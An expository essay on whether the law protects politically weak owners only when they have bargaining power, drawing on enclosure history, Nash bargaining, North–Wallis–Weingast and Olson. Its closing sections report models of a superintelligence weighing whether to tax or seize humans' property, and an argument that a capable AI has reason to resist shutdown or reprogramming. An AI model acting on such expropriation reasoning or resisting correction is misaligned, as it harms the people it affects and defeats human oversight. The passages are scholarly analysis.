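# Whether Legal Protection of Politically Weak Property Holders Depends on Their Bargaining Power

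## What weakness, protection and bargaining power mean

Property rights are claims to hold, use and pass on things, and other people and the state accept these claims as binding. Some owners can defend their claims themselves by fighting, voting, leaving with what they own, or stopping work that others need. A politically weak holder can do none of this, and so cannot make anyone worse off for taking their property. The law sometimes protects such people and sometimes helps to dispossess them, and historians, economists and lawyers disagree about why.

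An English cottager in the eighteenth century might keep a cow on the village common and cut his fuel on uncultivated land. Enclosure divided common land into separate fenced holdings, usually under an Act of Parliament. According to *The Village Labourer*, J. L. and Barbara Hammond's history of the rural poor, the cottager lost the pasture, the fuel and the strip he tilled, and from then on lived on wages alone. A retired American today does no work that others depend on, but her Social Security pension still arrives every month.

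The pensioner hardly has a better title than the cottager, who lost a use that rested on old custom. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960, published on Justia with its official summary), the US Supreme Court held that a worker's interest in old-age benefits is not like the holder's interest in an annuity, and that Congress had kept the power to alter or repeal any part of the scheme. The Social Security Administration's *Other Legal Rulings* lists the case as settling whether paying the tax creates a contractual right. The pensioner keeps her income even though Congress could lawfully cut it.

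Something other than legal title must explain the difference between them. Perhaps pensioners are protected because they vote. Perhaps landlords stood to gain from taking the common, while nobody in particular gains from stopping a pension. Breaking the promise to one generation might also alarm everyone who is still paying in, or people may think it wrong to leave the old without money. These guesses correspond to four explanations: protection depends on the holder's power, it depends on what the strong party stands to gain, property is a general rule that is dangerous to break, or law and conscience restrain the strong.

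### Protection against whom

Legal protection has three layers. At the bottom, officials or neighbours recognize the title, so there is agreement about who owns a field. Above that, courts and police enforce the title against private takers. At the top, the title is also enforceable against the state, so the government must leave the field alone or pay for it.

The top layer is the puzzling one, because the constables who can evict a trespasser can also evict the owner. Wallis (2011), in *Politics, Economics, and Violence*, asks what stops a government from expropriating property when it is strong enough to protect it, and calls this the Weingast paradox, after the political scientist Barry Weingast. Wallis adds that governments may be able to enforce some rules reliably without enforcing the same rules for everyone. He distinguishes impersonal rules, which apply equally to all, from rules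 that depend on the group or organization a person belongs to. An owner can therefore have little protection under a legal system that works well for other people.

The pensioner's case shows that the layers of protection can differ in strength. Anyone who stole her payment would face prosecution, but she has only a weak constitutional defence against Congress.

### What counts as a taking

A taking is any loss of property imposed on an owner without their free consent. Confiscation at gunpoint is the most obvious form, but a taker who can use the law has little reason to break it. He can force a sale and set the price. A legislature can tax one group's land and exempt everyone else's. A tax that everyone pays at the same rate is a borderline case, and it matters less here because the strong pay it too. A court can declare an owner incapable and appoint a guardian who controls the property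 and can sign for the owner. A government in debt can let prices rise and repay savers the full sum it owes in money that buys half as much.

Judges can also redefine the title by ruling that a supposed right was only a favour. English labourers had long sent their wives and children to glean, or gather the grain left after harvest. *The Village Labourer* values one family's gleaning at six or seven weeks' wages. In 1788 a majority of the Court of Common Pleas ruled that the poor had no legal right to glean, partly on the ground that the practice was bad for them. Farmers could then keep out anyone they disliked.

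Compensation can still end in dispossession if the recipients cannot afford to keep what they are given. A gentleman at St Neots complained to the agricultural writer Arthur Young in 1791 that poor families there had received about half a rood, an eighth of an acre, in place of pasture for a cow. The families had recognized title to the plots but could not afford to fence them, so they sold them for £5. *The Village Labourer* gives a fencing rate for neighbouring Bedfordshire, and at that rate a hedge round a square plot of this size would have cost more than £9.

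### Leverage, own and borrowed

Leverage is what a party can withhold from the other side, plus the harm it can inflict. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a strong party that cares nothing for a weak one. In the model, the strong party will leave the weak party at most a share 1 − θ + γ of resources, where θ is the fraction of its full output that the strong party could produce without the weak party's cooperation, and γ is the fraction it would lose in a conflict. If the strong party could produce 85 per cent alone and would lose 5 per cent in a conflict, the weak party can keep at most 20 per cent.

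Both terms are easy to overrate. A labourer gains no bargaining power by threatening to withhold work if the farmer can replace him with a neighbour, however much the farmer needs labour. Mohseni proves more generally that a buyer can play identical groups of suppliers off against each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Because γ is a fraction, the same riot deters a rich taker less than a poor one.

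Many owners with no leverage of their own rely on borrowed power, which is protection from someone stronger, such as kin, voters, an ally or a court. Wallis describes how it can arise where no neutral state exists. Two leaders agree to back one another. Both get more from their followers in peace than in war, so each has reason to believe that the other will not fight. Each can then act as an outside enforcer of the bargains the other makes with his own followers. The followers gain security they could not have produced themselves, but it depends on how strong the leaders' reasons are for keeping the peace.

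### The same bargain with two fallbacks

The disagreement point is what each party has left if bargaining fails. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people of equal bargaining skill would agree on. He assumed that they never pass up a deal both would prefer, that identical positions bring identical gains, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome. Under these assumptions, they choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. When both measure their gains in money, each gains the same amount.

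Suppose, then, that a weak and a strong party have 100 to divide if they agree. Without a deal the weak party has 10 and the strong party 60. Agreement adds 30, each side gains 15, and they end with 25 and 75. (If the weak party gets x, the product is (x − 10)(40 − x), which peaks at x = 25.)

Nash confined that paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, so it assumes there is no theft. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, added threats. If the strong party can seize everything, but doing so destroys 10 of the 100, the fallbacks become 0 for the weak party and 90 for the strong party. An agreement saves the 10 that seizure would destroy, and splitting it equally gives the weak party 5 and the strong party 95.

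| | Weak party's fallback | Strong party's fallback | Gain from agreeing | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong cannot take | 10 | 60 | 30 | 25 / 75 |
| The strong can take | 0 | 90 | 10 | 5 / 95 |

The weak party will sign the second deal because 5 is better than nothing, but it would have had 10 if the two had never met. Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from this no-interaction baseline, and points out that bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. An agreement can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides, and still leave the weaker side poorer than it was. So an owner's consent counts as free only if refusing would have left the owner with what he or she already had. The 5/95 contract fails this test, which makes it a taking even though nobody has used force.

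Bargaining skill matters much less than the fallback. A weak party would get 16 in the first case even if it won only a fifth of the gain, but only 8 in the second case even if it won four fifths.

If the weak party in the second case can burn 20 worth of the taker's haystacks, the fallbacks are 0 for the weak party and 70 for the taker, and the weak party's share rises to 15, leaving the taker 85. A court that fines the taker 20 produces the same split.

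### What would count against the power view

If every protector counts as a form of power, the claim that protection follows power cannot be tested. When a court protects a powerless owner, a defender of the claim can reply that the court is her power. The same reply works for a parliament, a church, public opinion or even the stronger party's own conscience, since guilt can deter that party. The claim would then hold whatever happened, so it could not help predict which owners will find a protector.

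Mohseni's treatment of law comes close to this difficulty but mostly avoids it. In that account, institutions may protect a weak party by giving the strong party more to lose from conflict, which is still a form of leverage. If laws still bind after the weak party has lost its leverage, the outcome depends on whether the enforcer cares. The model treats care as a separate variable, so it can distinguish protection due to the enforcer's care from protection due to the weak party's ability to retaliate. The power view needs the same separation to be testable.

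The bargaining-power view would be wrong if the law gave lasting protection to holders who had neither leverage nor a self-interested protector, and the strong went without assets they wanted as a result. Protecting a reservation in a desert is therefore weak evidence against the view until someone finds oil there. The protection must also last long enough for the strong to notice that they could take the asset and for habit to stop restraining them. A protector is self-interested if he gets votes, revenue, allies or safety from helping, and would still get them if he cared nothing about the owner or the rule. Cases where the strong spare weak owners out of fear for their own titles do not refute the view, because the strong are then protecting themselves.

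Real motives are rarely so easy to separate. Handy (2019), in *The enchantment of property*, finds that prominent members of the Board of Agriculture, which campaigned for the new farming and against cottages, also appealed passionately for cottagers to be given land to reduce poverty. Local taxes paid for poor relief, so these appeals could have come from pity or from a wish to lower taxes. The best evidence probably comes from cases where the protector's interest disappears, because they show whether the protection survives. The conscience view needs an equally strict test, since its defenders can always say that people who took land never really believed in the rule.

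### When power is shifting

So far this describes one bargain at one moment, and Nash assumed in 1953 that the parties' agreement would be enforceable. A commitment problem arises when nobody can enforce the agreement and power is shifting, because a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Suppose the strong party in the example cannot take this year but will be able to next year, and it promises to go on paying 25. Next year, keeping that promise would leave it 20 worse off than the terms it could then impose, and the weak party can see this today. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon used this problem to explain why states fight wars that both would rather avoid. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it understands its rival's motives perfectly and expects no invasion. Powell, in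 *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, argues that fighting breaks out when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, because even handing over everything there is to share today would not make up for the later loss. Politically weak holders usually cannot fight today either, so their problem is whether anyone will make the strong keep their promises.

People now ask this question about humans and AI because machines that could do all human work and had nothing to fear from human resistance would leave people with property but no bargaining power. Mohseni argues that people would then stay as well off as before only if the machines cared about them. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that a law accepted by both humans and machines would let humans live on the income from their property.

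## The view that protection follows power

One view is that some people keep their property because they or their allies can defend it. On this view, a title deed reflects a balance of power and is worth little once that balance changes. People can hold this view without approving of what it describes, since they claim only that it predicts who will lose their land.

### Allocation by strength alone

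Economists usually assume that people own things and trade when both sides gain. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, replace ownership with a ranking by strength. In their model, a stronger person can take whatever a weaker person holds without using up any resources, though each person can consume only a limited amount. The jungle is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that a weaker person has.

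Suppose three farmers can each work one plot. Anna is stronger than Bruno, and Bruno is stronger than Clara. Anna prefers the hill, Bruno the riverbank, and Clara the marsh. Each takes the plot they prefer and nobody disturbs anyone, so all three appear to be secure owners. Then somebody finds copper under the marsh, and Anna takes that plot instead. Bruno stays by the river. Clara knows she would lose a fight, so she gives up the marsh without one and moves to the hill that Anna has left.

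Clara had kept the marsh only because nobody stronger wanted it. The new division of the plots is also efficient in the economist's sense, since no reshuffling would help one farmer without hurting another. Piccione and Rubinstein show that several standard results about competitive markets also hold in the jungle, so we cannot infer from an allocation's efficiency that anyone consented to it.

Richter and Rubinstein (2024) point out in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, a later textbook chapter on the model, that power can come from rank, seniority or charm as well as brute force. This broader definition makes the model more realistic, but if the pity Clara arouses also counted as power, the view would again be impossible to test.

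The model also treats strength as something each person has alone, but Bruno and Clara could attack Anna together, or while she sleeps. Wallis and North (2013), in a rough working draft titled *Coordination and Coercion*, argue that a king cannot defeat a coalition of his own armed followers by himself, so he rules only as long as he can hold the coalition together. A serious version of the power view therefore has to explain how armed people cooperate.

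### How armed men keep the peace

North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, start with two armed leaders who keep the peace because each earns more from his land and people that way than by fighting. North and colleagues call these earnings rents, meaning income above what an asset would bring in its next best use. Both men keep their weapons, partly to balance each other and partly to intimidate their own followers.

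The peace lasts only while the rents are large, so the two leaders have to keep out newcomers, who would compete the rents away and leave everyone with less to lose from a fight. They can also win support by granting exclusive rights. If they give one merchant the sole right to trade across the border, his income depends on their staying in power. Priests, teachers and officials get privileges on similar terms. The result is a limited access order, a society that keeps the peace by reserving valuable rights and organizations for those able to use violence and for their allies.

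Such a coalition cannot grow without limit. Each new member makes it more likely to survive, but also spreads the rents more thinly and makes any one member's departure less of a threat. North and colleagues think this threat secures a privileged person's rights, because a ruler who cheats a powerful lord may lose him to a rival. They conclude that property law began with elites defining their own rights.

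A peasant cannot make such a threat, because the coalition does not need his support to survive. He therefore has no reason to believe its promises, whatever is in the constitution. North and colleagues expect him to invest less than he would with secure rights, work slowly, and hide what he has from his lord. He may also look for a patron. In many poor countries, politicians supply public water below cost to people who vote for them. This gives the poor some protection, but only as long as the patron needs their votes.

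The theory also implies that a faction's wealth has to match its strength. A faction that gets much less than it could win by fighting has a reason to fight, so the others must find something to give it. They could easily take that from people who cannot fight for their property.

*Limited access orders in the developing world* (North, Wallis and colleagues 2007) applies this description to every country before about 1800 and to low- and middle-income countries today. Only about two dozen countries have become what the 2006 paper calls open access orders, in which anyone may form organizations and the rules apply impersonally.

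### The doorstep conditions

If rights begin as elite privileges, it is hard to explain how other people gain them. North and colleagues name three "doorstep conditions" that make this possible, each of which must serve the elite's interests at the time.

The elite needs the rule of law in its own dealings, with courts that apply the law without bias and whose decisions bind its members. The law may still be unfair. For example, it can give earls more rights than merchants, as long as it treats all earls alike.

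Organizations, including the state, also have to outlive their members. Roman emperors left wills that disposed of their property and even named their heirs, but their successors routinely ignored these wills and could break a dead emperor's agreements without punishment. Medieval kings often felt no duty to repay what their fathers had borrowed. A state that lasts only as long as its ruler cannot credibly promise to uphold a company for longer than that.

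Finally, a political body has to control all the armed forces. North and colleagues think this is the hardest condition to meet, because unarmed members of the coalition have good reason to fear a single army. They will accept one only if they agree on when it may use force, and if merchants, churches and other civilian organizations are strong enough to punish a government that breaks the agreement. Once they accept it, a merchant no longer needs an armed patron in case of civil war, and can do business with strangers.

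These conditions make wider rights possible but do not guarantee them. North and colleagues think that classical Greece, republican Rome and the city-states of Renaissance Italy met the conditions but did not go on to widen rights. Access widens when the elite gains from widening it, sometimes by accident. In the 1810s Massachusetts taxed bank capital to keep new banks out. The state owned shares in the banks it was protecting, but it soon found that the tax brought in more than the dividends, so it sold its shares and let anyone open a bank. By the early 1830s the tax supplied more than half of the state's revenue, and Massachusetts had more banks than any other state. The bankers who benefited did not have to threaten anyone, because the legislature wanted the money.

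### What makes a rule impersonal

For Wallis and North, an impersonal rule must treat people equally in both its wording and its enforcement. A government has to enforce it, everyone has to know it, and people have to be able to see that officials ignore who the parties are. A village custom usually fails this test. People keep it because they will meet again, so it protects a popular neighbour better than a stranger. No society makes all its rules impersonal, and many governments pass laws that look impersonal but that they cannot enforce impersonally.

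Wallis and North's explanation of how such rules arise starts with the elite. If members of the coalition cannot get equal treatment from one another, nobody else can expect it from them. Powerful people will let a government use force against them only when its courts make their dealings with one another more valuable. Two merchants, for example, can risk a larger venture if a court will settle their disputes fairly. In this account the elite hands over its weapons because it wants the courts, whereas in the usual account a government first becomes strong enough to coerce everyone and then imposes order.

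Even an impersonal rule may do little for the weak. A rule that nobody may enter another person's field after the harvest applies to squires and labourers alike, but the squires lost nothing from the 1788 ruling against gleaning. Impersonal enforcement protects whatever titles people already have, so a good deal depends on who could influence how those titles were defined.

### Why an armed man might stay outside

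North and colleagues take it for granted that armed men want to join the coalition. van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016), in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, question this with a formal model. Each armed man first chooses to join the coalition or to operate alone as a warlord. The coalition then sets a tax on the producers it controls, and finally the producers decide how hard to work. With *e* coalition members and *w* warlords, the coalition controls the share

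ρ = θeᵐ / (θeᵐ + wᵐ)

of all output, where θ measures how well its members cooperate and *m* how much numbers count. Warlords take everything within their reach, because they cannot count on holding the same territory later. The coalition can afford to wait, so it chooses the tax rate that raises the most revenue. That rate is 1 − α, where α is the percentage by which output rises when effort rises by 1 per cent. Armed men keep switching sides until both occupations pay the same.

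The table applies these formulas to 100 armed men, with *m* set to 0.5, the value van Bavel and colleagues use in their illustrations.

| Return to effort (α) | Cooperation (θ) | Coalition's tax rate | Armed men in the coalition | Share of all output taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 40% | 39 | 63% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 30% | 26 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 40% | 72 | 48% |

When work becomes more productive, the coalition cuts its tax from 40 to 30 per cent, but producers hardly benefit. The lower tax leads them to work harder, and warlords seize some of the extra output. Warlords lose no revenue from the tax cut, so armed men leave the coalition, and the total share taken from producers falls by only one percentage point. Better cooperation within the coalition helps producers much more. Doubling θ lowers the share taken to 48 per cent and raises output by two thirds. A ruler's interest in a productive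 population may therefore not be enough to protect it if he cannot keep his coalition together.

Van Bavel and colleagues also correct North and colleagues' assumption that elites founded the important organizations and that these relied on the state. From the eleventh century, European craftsmen, traders and peasants founded thousands of guilds and town and village communities, often with their own courts. They used boycotts, strikes and embargoes to keep part of their output away from lords. In the model, producers work harder when they can shield a larger share of their output, which at first raises armed men's earnings. Beyond some point, further shielding lowers those earnings. That might explain why lords tolerated guilds for a while.

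Some of these organizations learned to fight. At the Battle of the Golden Spurs in 1302, militias from Flemish guilds, towns and villages defeated an army that included 2,500 noble knights. The victory strengthened the guilds and towns of the Low Countries legally and militarily. Between the fifteenth and eighteenth centuries, as princes acquired larger armies, the towns lost much of their independence. Some town leaders joined the elite, and Florence, a city of craftsmen, took part of what the surrounding peasants produced, which they could not resist. This history changes the account of where power comes from, but it fits the view that protection follows power, because craftsmen were secure while they could resist.

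### A promise that rulers cannot sell

Taking property is often wasteful, so one might expect the weak to pay the powerful not to do it. Suppose a field is worth 100 to the farmer and only 60 to the ruler. If the farmer pays the ruler 80 to leave it alone, both are better off than if the ruler takes it. This idea in its general form is called the political Coase theorem, after the economist Ronald Coase. As Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas put it in *The Political Coase Theorem*, people who can bargain without cost should agree on efficient policies however unequal their bargaining power. North's own early work took a similar view. Gray (2016) writes in *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development* that it explained changes in institutions as voluntary bargains in which the winners compensated the losers, which excluded the possibility of a taking.

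Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that such bargains fail because no outside agency can hold a ruler to his word. Once the farmer has paid, the ruler can keep the 80 and take the field as well, which leaves him with 140. The farmer expects this, so he pays nothing and plants less. The ruler is too powerful to make a credible promise. If someone could sue him for breaking it, the farmer would have a reason to pay. A promise can sometimes be credible because another powerful person benefits when the ruler keeps it, as when Mexican governments after 1876 gave influential politicians a stake in favoured firms. But this does not help an owner whom no such person wants as a partner.

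Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the argument in a laboratory. Their subjects reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when the ability to commit was unequal and when using it meant giving up political power. A laboratory cannot reproduce military force, but the result suggests that people fail to make these deals because they cannot trust each other's promises, even when they understand the gains.

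Acemoglu concludes that harmful institutions survive because they serve the people in power. In later work with James Robinson, he called these extractive institutions, meaning rules that let a narrow group take the output or assets of everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson also distinguish legal power, which comes from offices and votes, from actual power, which comes from weapons, money and the ability to organize. A crowd may have actual power for a few months during a crisis. If the elite promises it lower rents or cheaper bread, the promise will lapse when the crowd goes home, so the crowd does better to demand the vote, which turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one. They use this reasoning to explain why European elites widened the franchise in the nineteenth century.

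A group can also gain legal power without gaining much actual power. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, but white landowners kept their land and used violence and economic pressure to limit the vote's effect. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men.

### Settlers who lived and settlers who died

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of extractive institutions is *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, which Acemoglu published with Simon Johnson and Robinson in 2001. They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and insisted on the property rights they knew from home. Where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonial powers sent few settlers and built institutions to extract wealth, and these institutions often outlasted the empires.

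Rich countries can afford better courts, so finding that they also have more secure property is weak evidence that secure property made them rich. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson therefore used the death rates of early European soldiers, bishops and settlers as an instrument, a variable that should affect present income only through its effect on institutions. Across 64 former colonies, they compared income per head in 1995 with a rating, from 0 to 10, of how safe investors were from expropriation between 1985 and 1995. In their main estimate, a country one point higher on the scale had about 2.6 times the income (a coefficient of 0.94 on log income). Without the death rates, the estimate was about 1.7 times (0.52).

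David Albouy challenged the death rates in 2012. He found that the figures for 36 of the 64 countries were borrowed from other countries, sometimes on mistaken evidence. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign, who died much faster. When Albouy allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and expropriation risk was no longer robust, and the income estimates became too imprecise to rely on. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had dropped almost 60 per cent of their sample, including all of Latin America, despite good evidence that Europeans died in large numbers in many of those places. They also argued that he had coded campaigns inconsistently, and that their results grew stronger when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates.

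The figure of 0.94 probably deserves little weight after this exchange. Even perfect mortality data would leave other doubts, since settlers brought schooling and trade connections as well as property law. The larger problem for the question of weak owners is that the rating measured the risk to investors, and a government can treat investors well while it evicts villagers. Australia, Canada and the United States rate highly, but settlers there gained secure titles to land that other people had lost. A colony that wanted settlers had to offer terms they would accept, which gave them leverage that the people already living there lacked. This history supports the power view more directly than the regression does.

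### Whose property became safer after 1688

In England, the government did learn to keep its promises. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers. After James II fled in 1688, Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary on terms that limited their power. North and Weingast (1989) argued that these limits made the Crown a safer borrower, since it now needed Parliament's consent for taxes and could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against it. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697.

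North and colleagues later described the change as a case of the second doorstep condition, because responsibility for the debt moved from the king to the "king-in-parliament", a body that outlived its members. Lenders could trust it partly because people like themselves sat in it, and a king who defaulted would still have needed those members to approve his taxes.

The owners who gained were therefore lenders, merchants and landowners. Most English people had no vote, and the settlement of 1688 gave them no new defence against Parliament. Parliament had stopped the king from seizing squires' money, but it later passed the Acts that enclosed cottagers' commons. If the settlement had rested on a general respect for property, one would expect cottagers to have gained from it too, but they gained very little, as the power view would predict.

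### Why harmless people are safe in open access orders

The view easily explains the cottager's case, but the case of a harmless owner in a modern democracy is much harder to explain. A ninety-year-old widow might have some savings but no children, belong to no organization, and be too ill to move abroad. Her single vote will not decide an election. Governments in open access orders let people like her keep their savings year after year, although taking the savings would be easy.

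North and colleagues offer several reasons why such governments follow the rules. These societies have many firms, unions and clubs that can react together when officials break a well-known rule, even if they formed for other purposes. Capital and skilled workers can leave. Governments that rely on broad taxes lose revenue when the economy shrinks. Opposition parties can win votes by defending people the government has wronged.

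Most of this protects people who can organize, move or vote in numbers. North and colleagues concede that an open access society can repress or exploit large groups, though they say this is very difficult when the victims have the right to form organizations and use them to fight back. The widow has that right but cannot use it. An opposition party might speak up for her to win other people's votes, but that leaves unexplained why those voters care about her.

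Gray doubts that open access orders work as North and colleagues describe. In their account, large companies in rich countries concentrate on markets and have little to do with politics. Gray objects that this makes the open order resemble a textbook perfect market and leaves out how powerful firms shape patents, company law and trade rules. She also complains that the theory treats ordinary people mainly as a mob for hire and barely addresses actual wars, revolutions and conquests. Supporting a brutal elite could look like sound policy if stability among the powerful came first. She also urges some caution about a theory that puts Tanzania in the 1970s in the same category as Nazi Germany.

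If Gray is right about the firms, the widow's safety is even harder to explain, because powerful groups in open access orders have kept more power than North and colleagues allow. Gray prefers the economist Mushtaq Khan's account, in which formal property rights hold in rich countries because capitalists earn most of their income through them. Capitalists' profits give them the power to sustain those rights and give the state the resources to do so. Poor countries have too few such profits to pay for effective courts, so powerful groups there protect their incomes through patrons and informal deals. Khan's account explains why rich countries have working courts, and the widow may simply benefit from courts that exist for the sake of others.

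Defenders of the power view have to explain why the powerful do not write exceptions into property law for politically weak owners. Such exceptions might alarm other owners, but then weak owners are protected by other owners' fear for their own property, and their own weakness no longer matters. English landowners made such exceptions against cottagers for generations, and the landowners' own titles remained secure.

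## The view that the strong protect what they profit from

A strong person may gain more from a weak owner's work than from the owner's property. In the jungle model, a plot was worth the same whoever held it. But if Clara's marsh is worth having only because she drains it every winter, Anna might do better to leave her there and take part of the crop. On this view, the weak keep something when the strong gain more by leaving it with them than by taking it.

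### Why a bandit might settle down

In the 1920s warlords controlled much of China, taxed it heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress other bandits, including the large band led by a robber called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred Feng to these bandits. The economist Mancur Olson wondered why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who leaves.

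*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) explains why a stationary bandit has more reason than a roving one to leave his victims something. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because the next bandit will get the rest. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share. His victims know they can keep what remains, so they plant and save more. He also gains by forbidding anyone to murder his taxpayers. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) concludes that he ends up with more than he could have plundered.

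Olson calls this ruler's stake in total output an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of all income also collects a third of any increase, so he will pay for canals as long as each additional dollar spent adds at least three dollars to national income. His subjects would gain from more canals than he builds, but they are still far better off than they were among roving bandits. Olson compares the ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

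### How much a secure ruler takes

Suppose people produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 20 per cent they produce 80 and the ruler gets 16. At 50 per cent they produce 50 and he gets 25. At 80 per cent they produce only 20 and he gets 16 again. A ruler who wants as much revenue as possible therefore stops at 50 per cent, where people produce half of what they would without the tax.

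Rulers who also earn income in the economy they tax take less, because the tax shrinks their own earnings. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, writes their share of output as F + (1 − F)t, where F is the fraction of market income they earn and t is the tax rate. The table uses the same response to taxes as before and leaves out the cost of public services.

| Rulers' share of market income (F) | Best tax rate for the rulers | Total output | Rulers receive | Everyone else keeps |
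|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One third | 25% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the bottom row, the rulers take nothing from people who have no power. McGuire finds more generally that rulers with a broad enough stake would tax only to pay for public services. Narrow groups behave much worse. Olson reckons that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until society loses a hundred times what the lobby gains.

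The good result in the bottom row also requires everyone to pay the same tax rate. McGuire considers a government that serves its own people perfectly but can tax an "internal colony", such as an ethnic minority, separately. It taxes the colony exactly as a selfish autocrat would. If the rulers in the bottom row could do this, they would tax themselves at zero and the other half of the economy at 50 per cent. The other half's output would fall from 50 to 25, of which it would keep 12.5. The rulers' income would rise from 50 to 62.5. English landowners had the same advantage over cottagers.

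The rate of 50 per cent comes from my assumed numbers, and real rulers might take far more. *How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?* (Usher 2014) disputes the common belief that the rate that raises the most revenue is well short of 100 per cent. If output falls by only 0.1 per cent when the share producers keep falls by 1 per cent, that rate is about 91 per cent. The ruler then takes 72 of the 79 units people produce and leaves them 7. People who cannot leave and must work to eat may respond to taxes about this weakly, so a ruler's self-interest protects them least.

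### Rulers in a hurry

Restraint benefits a ruler only later, so he has reason to show it only if he expects to remain in power. Olson argues that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any convenient asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year, such as a farm worth 1,000 that pays 50 a year in tax. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money. Subjects therefore have good reason to mean it when they shout "long live the king", and to welcome an heir the king cares about.

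A king's promise never to confiscate anything is no more credible than the promise Acemoglu's farmer refused to pay for. Olson finds no example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property. He also cites Bradford DeLong and Andrei Shleifer's finding that cities in medieval and early modern Europe grew much faster under less autocratic governments. This fits his theory, but it does not show whether the princes were impatient or taxed heavily year after year, since both would slow a city's growth.

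Some rulers want other things more than revenue. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's stationary bandit is too much like a profit-maximizer, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson allowed that autocrats want armies, prestige and more territory, but taxes help pay for these. A ruler who wants to remake society, however, may destroy farms that would have brought him good revenue.

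### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson asks when the ASI would refrain from taking everything, and weakens the humans' position step by step.

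At first a human government can punish theft, for example by cutting off the ASI's electricity. The ASI would prefer to steal, but it would rather trade than be punished, so it trades if it believes the threat. Humans will carry out the threat only when punishing a theft leaves them better off than tolerating it, so some thefts may go unpunished.

Thompson then considers an ASI that is too strong for humans to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. Humans can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so the local ASI may take only a moderate amount each year to keep them from leaving. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It helps only if the rivals do not collude, and it protects only what people can move, such as their skills and perhaps a refinery, but not a mine.

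Next, the rivals disappear and nobody can leave. The ASI can seize everything this year, which is worth S. People then have little reason to produce, so it gets only s in each later year. Or it can take a tax worth T every year. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on one unit received next year, and lies between 0 and 1. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when

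T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, or equivalently δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Stealing brings in 60 more than taxing this year but 30 less in every later year. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the ASI taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.67. At 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. It might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule so that people would invest more. But patience helps humans only if the ASI would get less each year from seized mines than from taxes. If it could run the seized mines with robots and get 60 a year (s = 60), the condition for taxing would require a discount factor of at least 1.5, which is impossible. At a discount factor of 0.9, stealing would be worth 640 and taxing 400, so a patient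 ASI would have more reason to take the mines than an impatient one. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that taxes bring in more each year than the ASI would get after a seizure.

Finally, Thompson gives the ASI a single chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Humans respond by producing only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves so little to steal that the ASI would do better to ignore them. It can still get more zinc by paying in advance, and does so if its discount factor is at least I/E, where I is its payoff from ignoring humans and E is the value of the zinc it would buy. With I at 30 and E at 50, the threshold is 0.6. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

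Thompson describes humans as worse off at each step, but when the ASI pays in advance, they receive their highest possible payoff, the same as when a government could punish theft. That payoff seems too high for people who cannot defend themselves, and it depends on the game ending as soon as they deliver the zinc. If the game continued after that, the ASI could take back its payment and keep the zinc. It might also force people to mine, which would make their threat to stop producing ineffective.

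### Trade as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein start from the present, when humans hold the legal power and AIs are property. A company has good reason to shut down or reprogram a capable AI whose goals differ from its own. The AI then has good reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to attack it. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to conflict.

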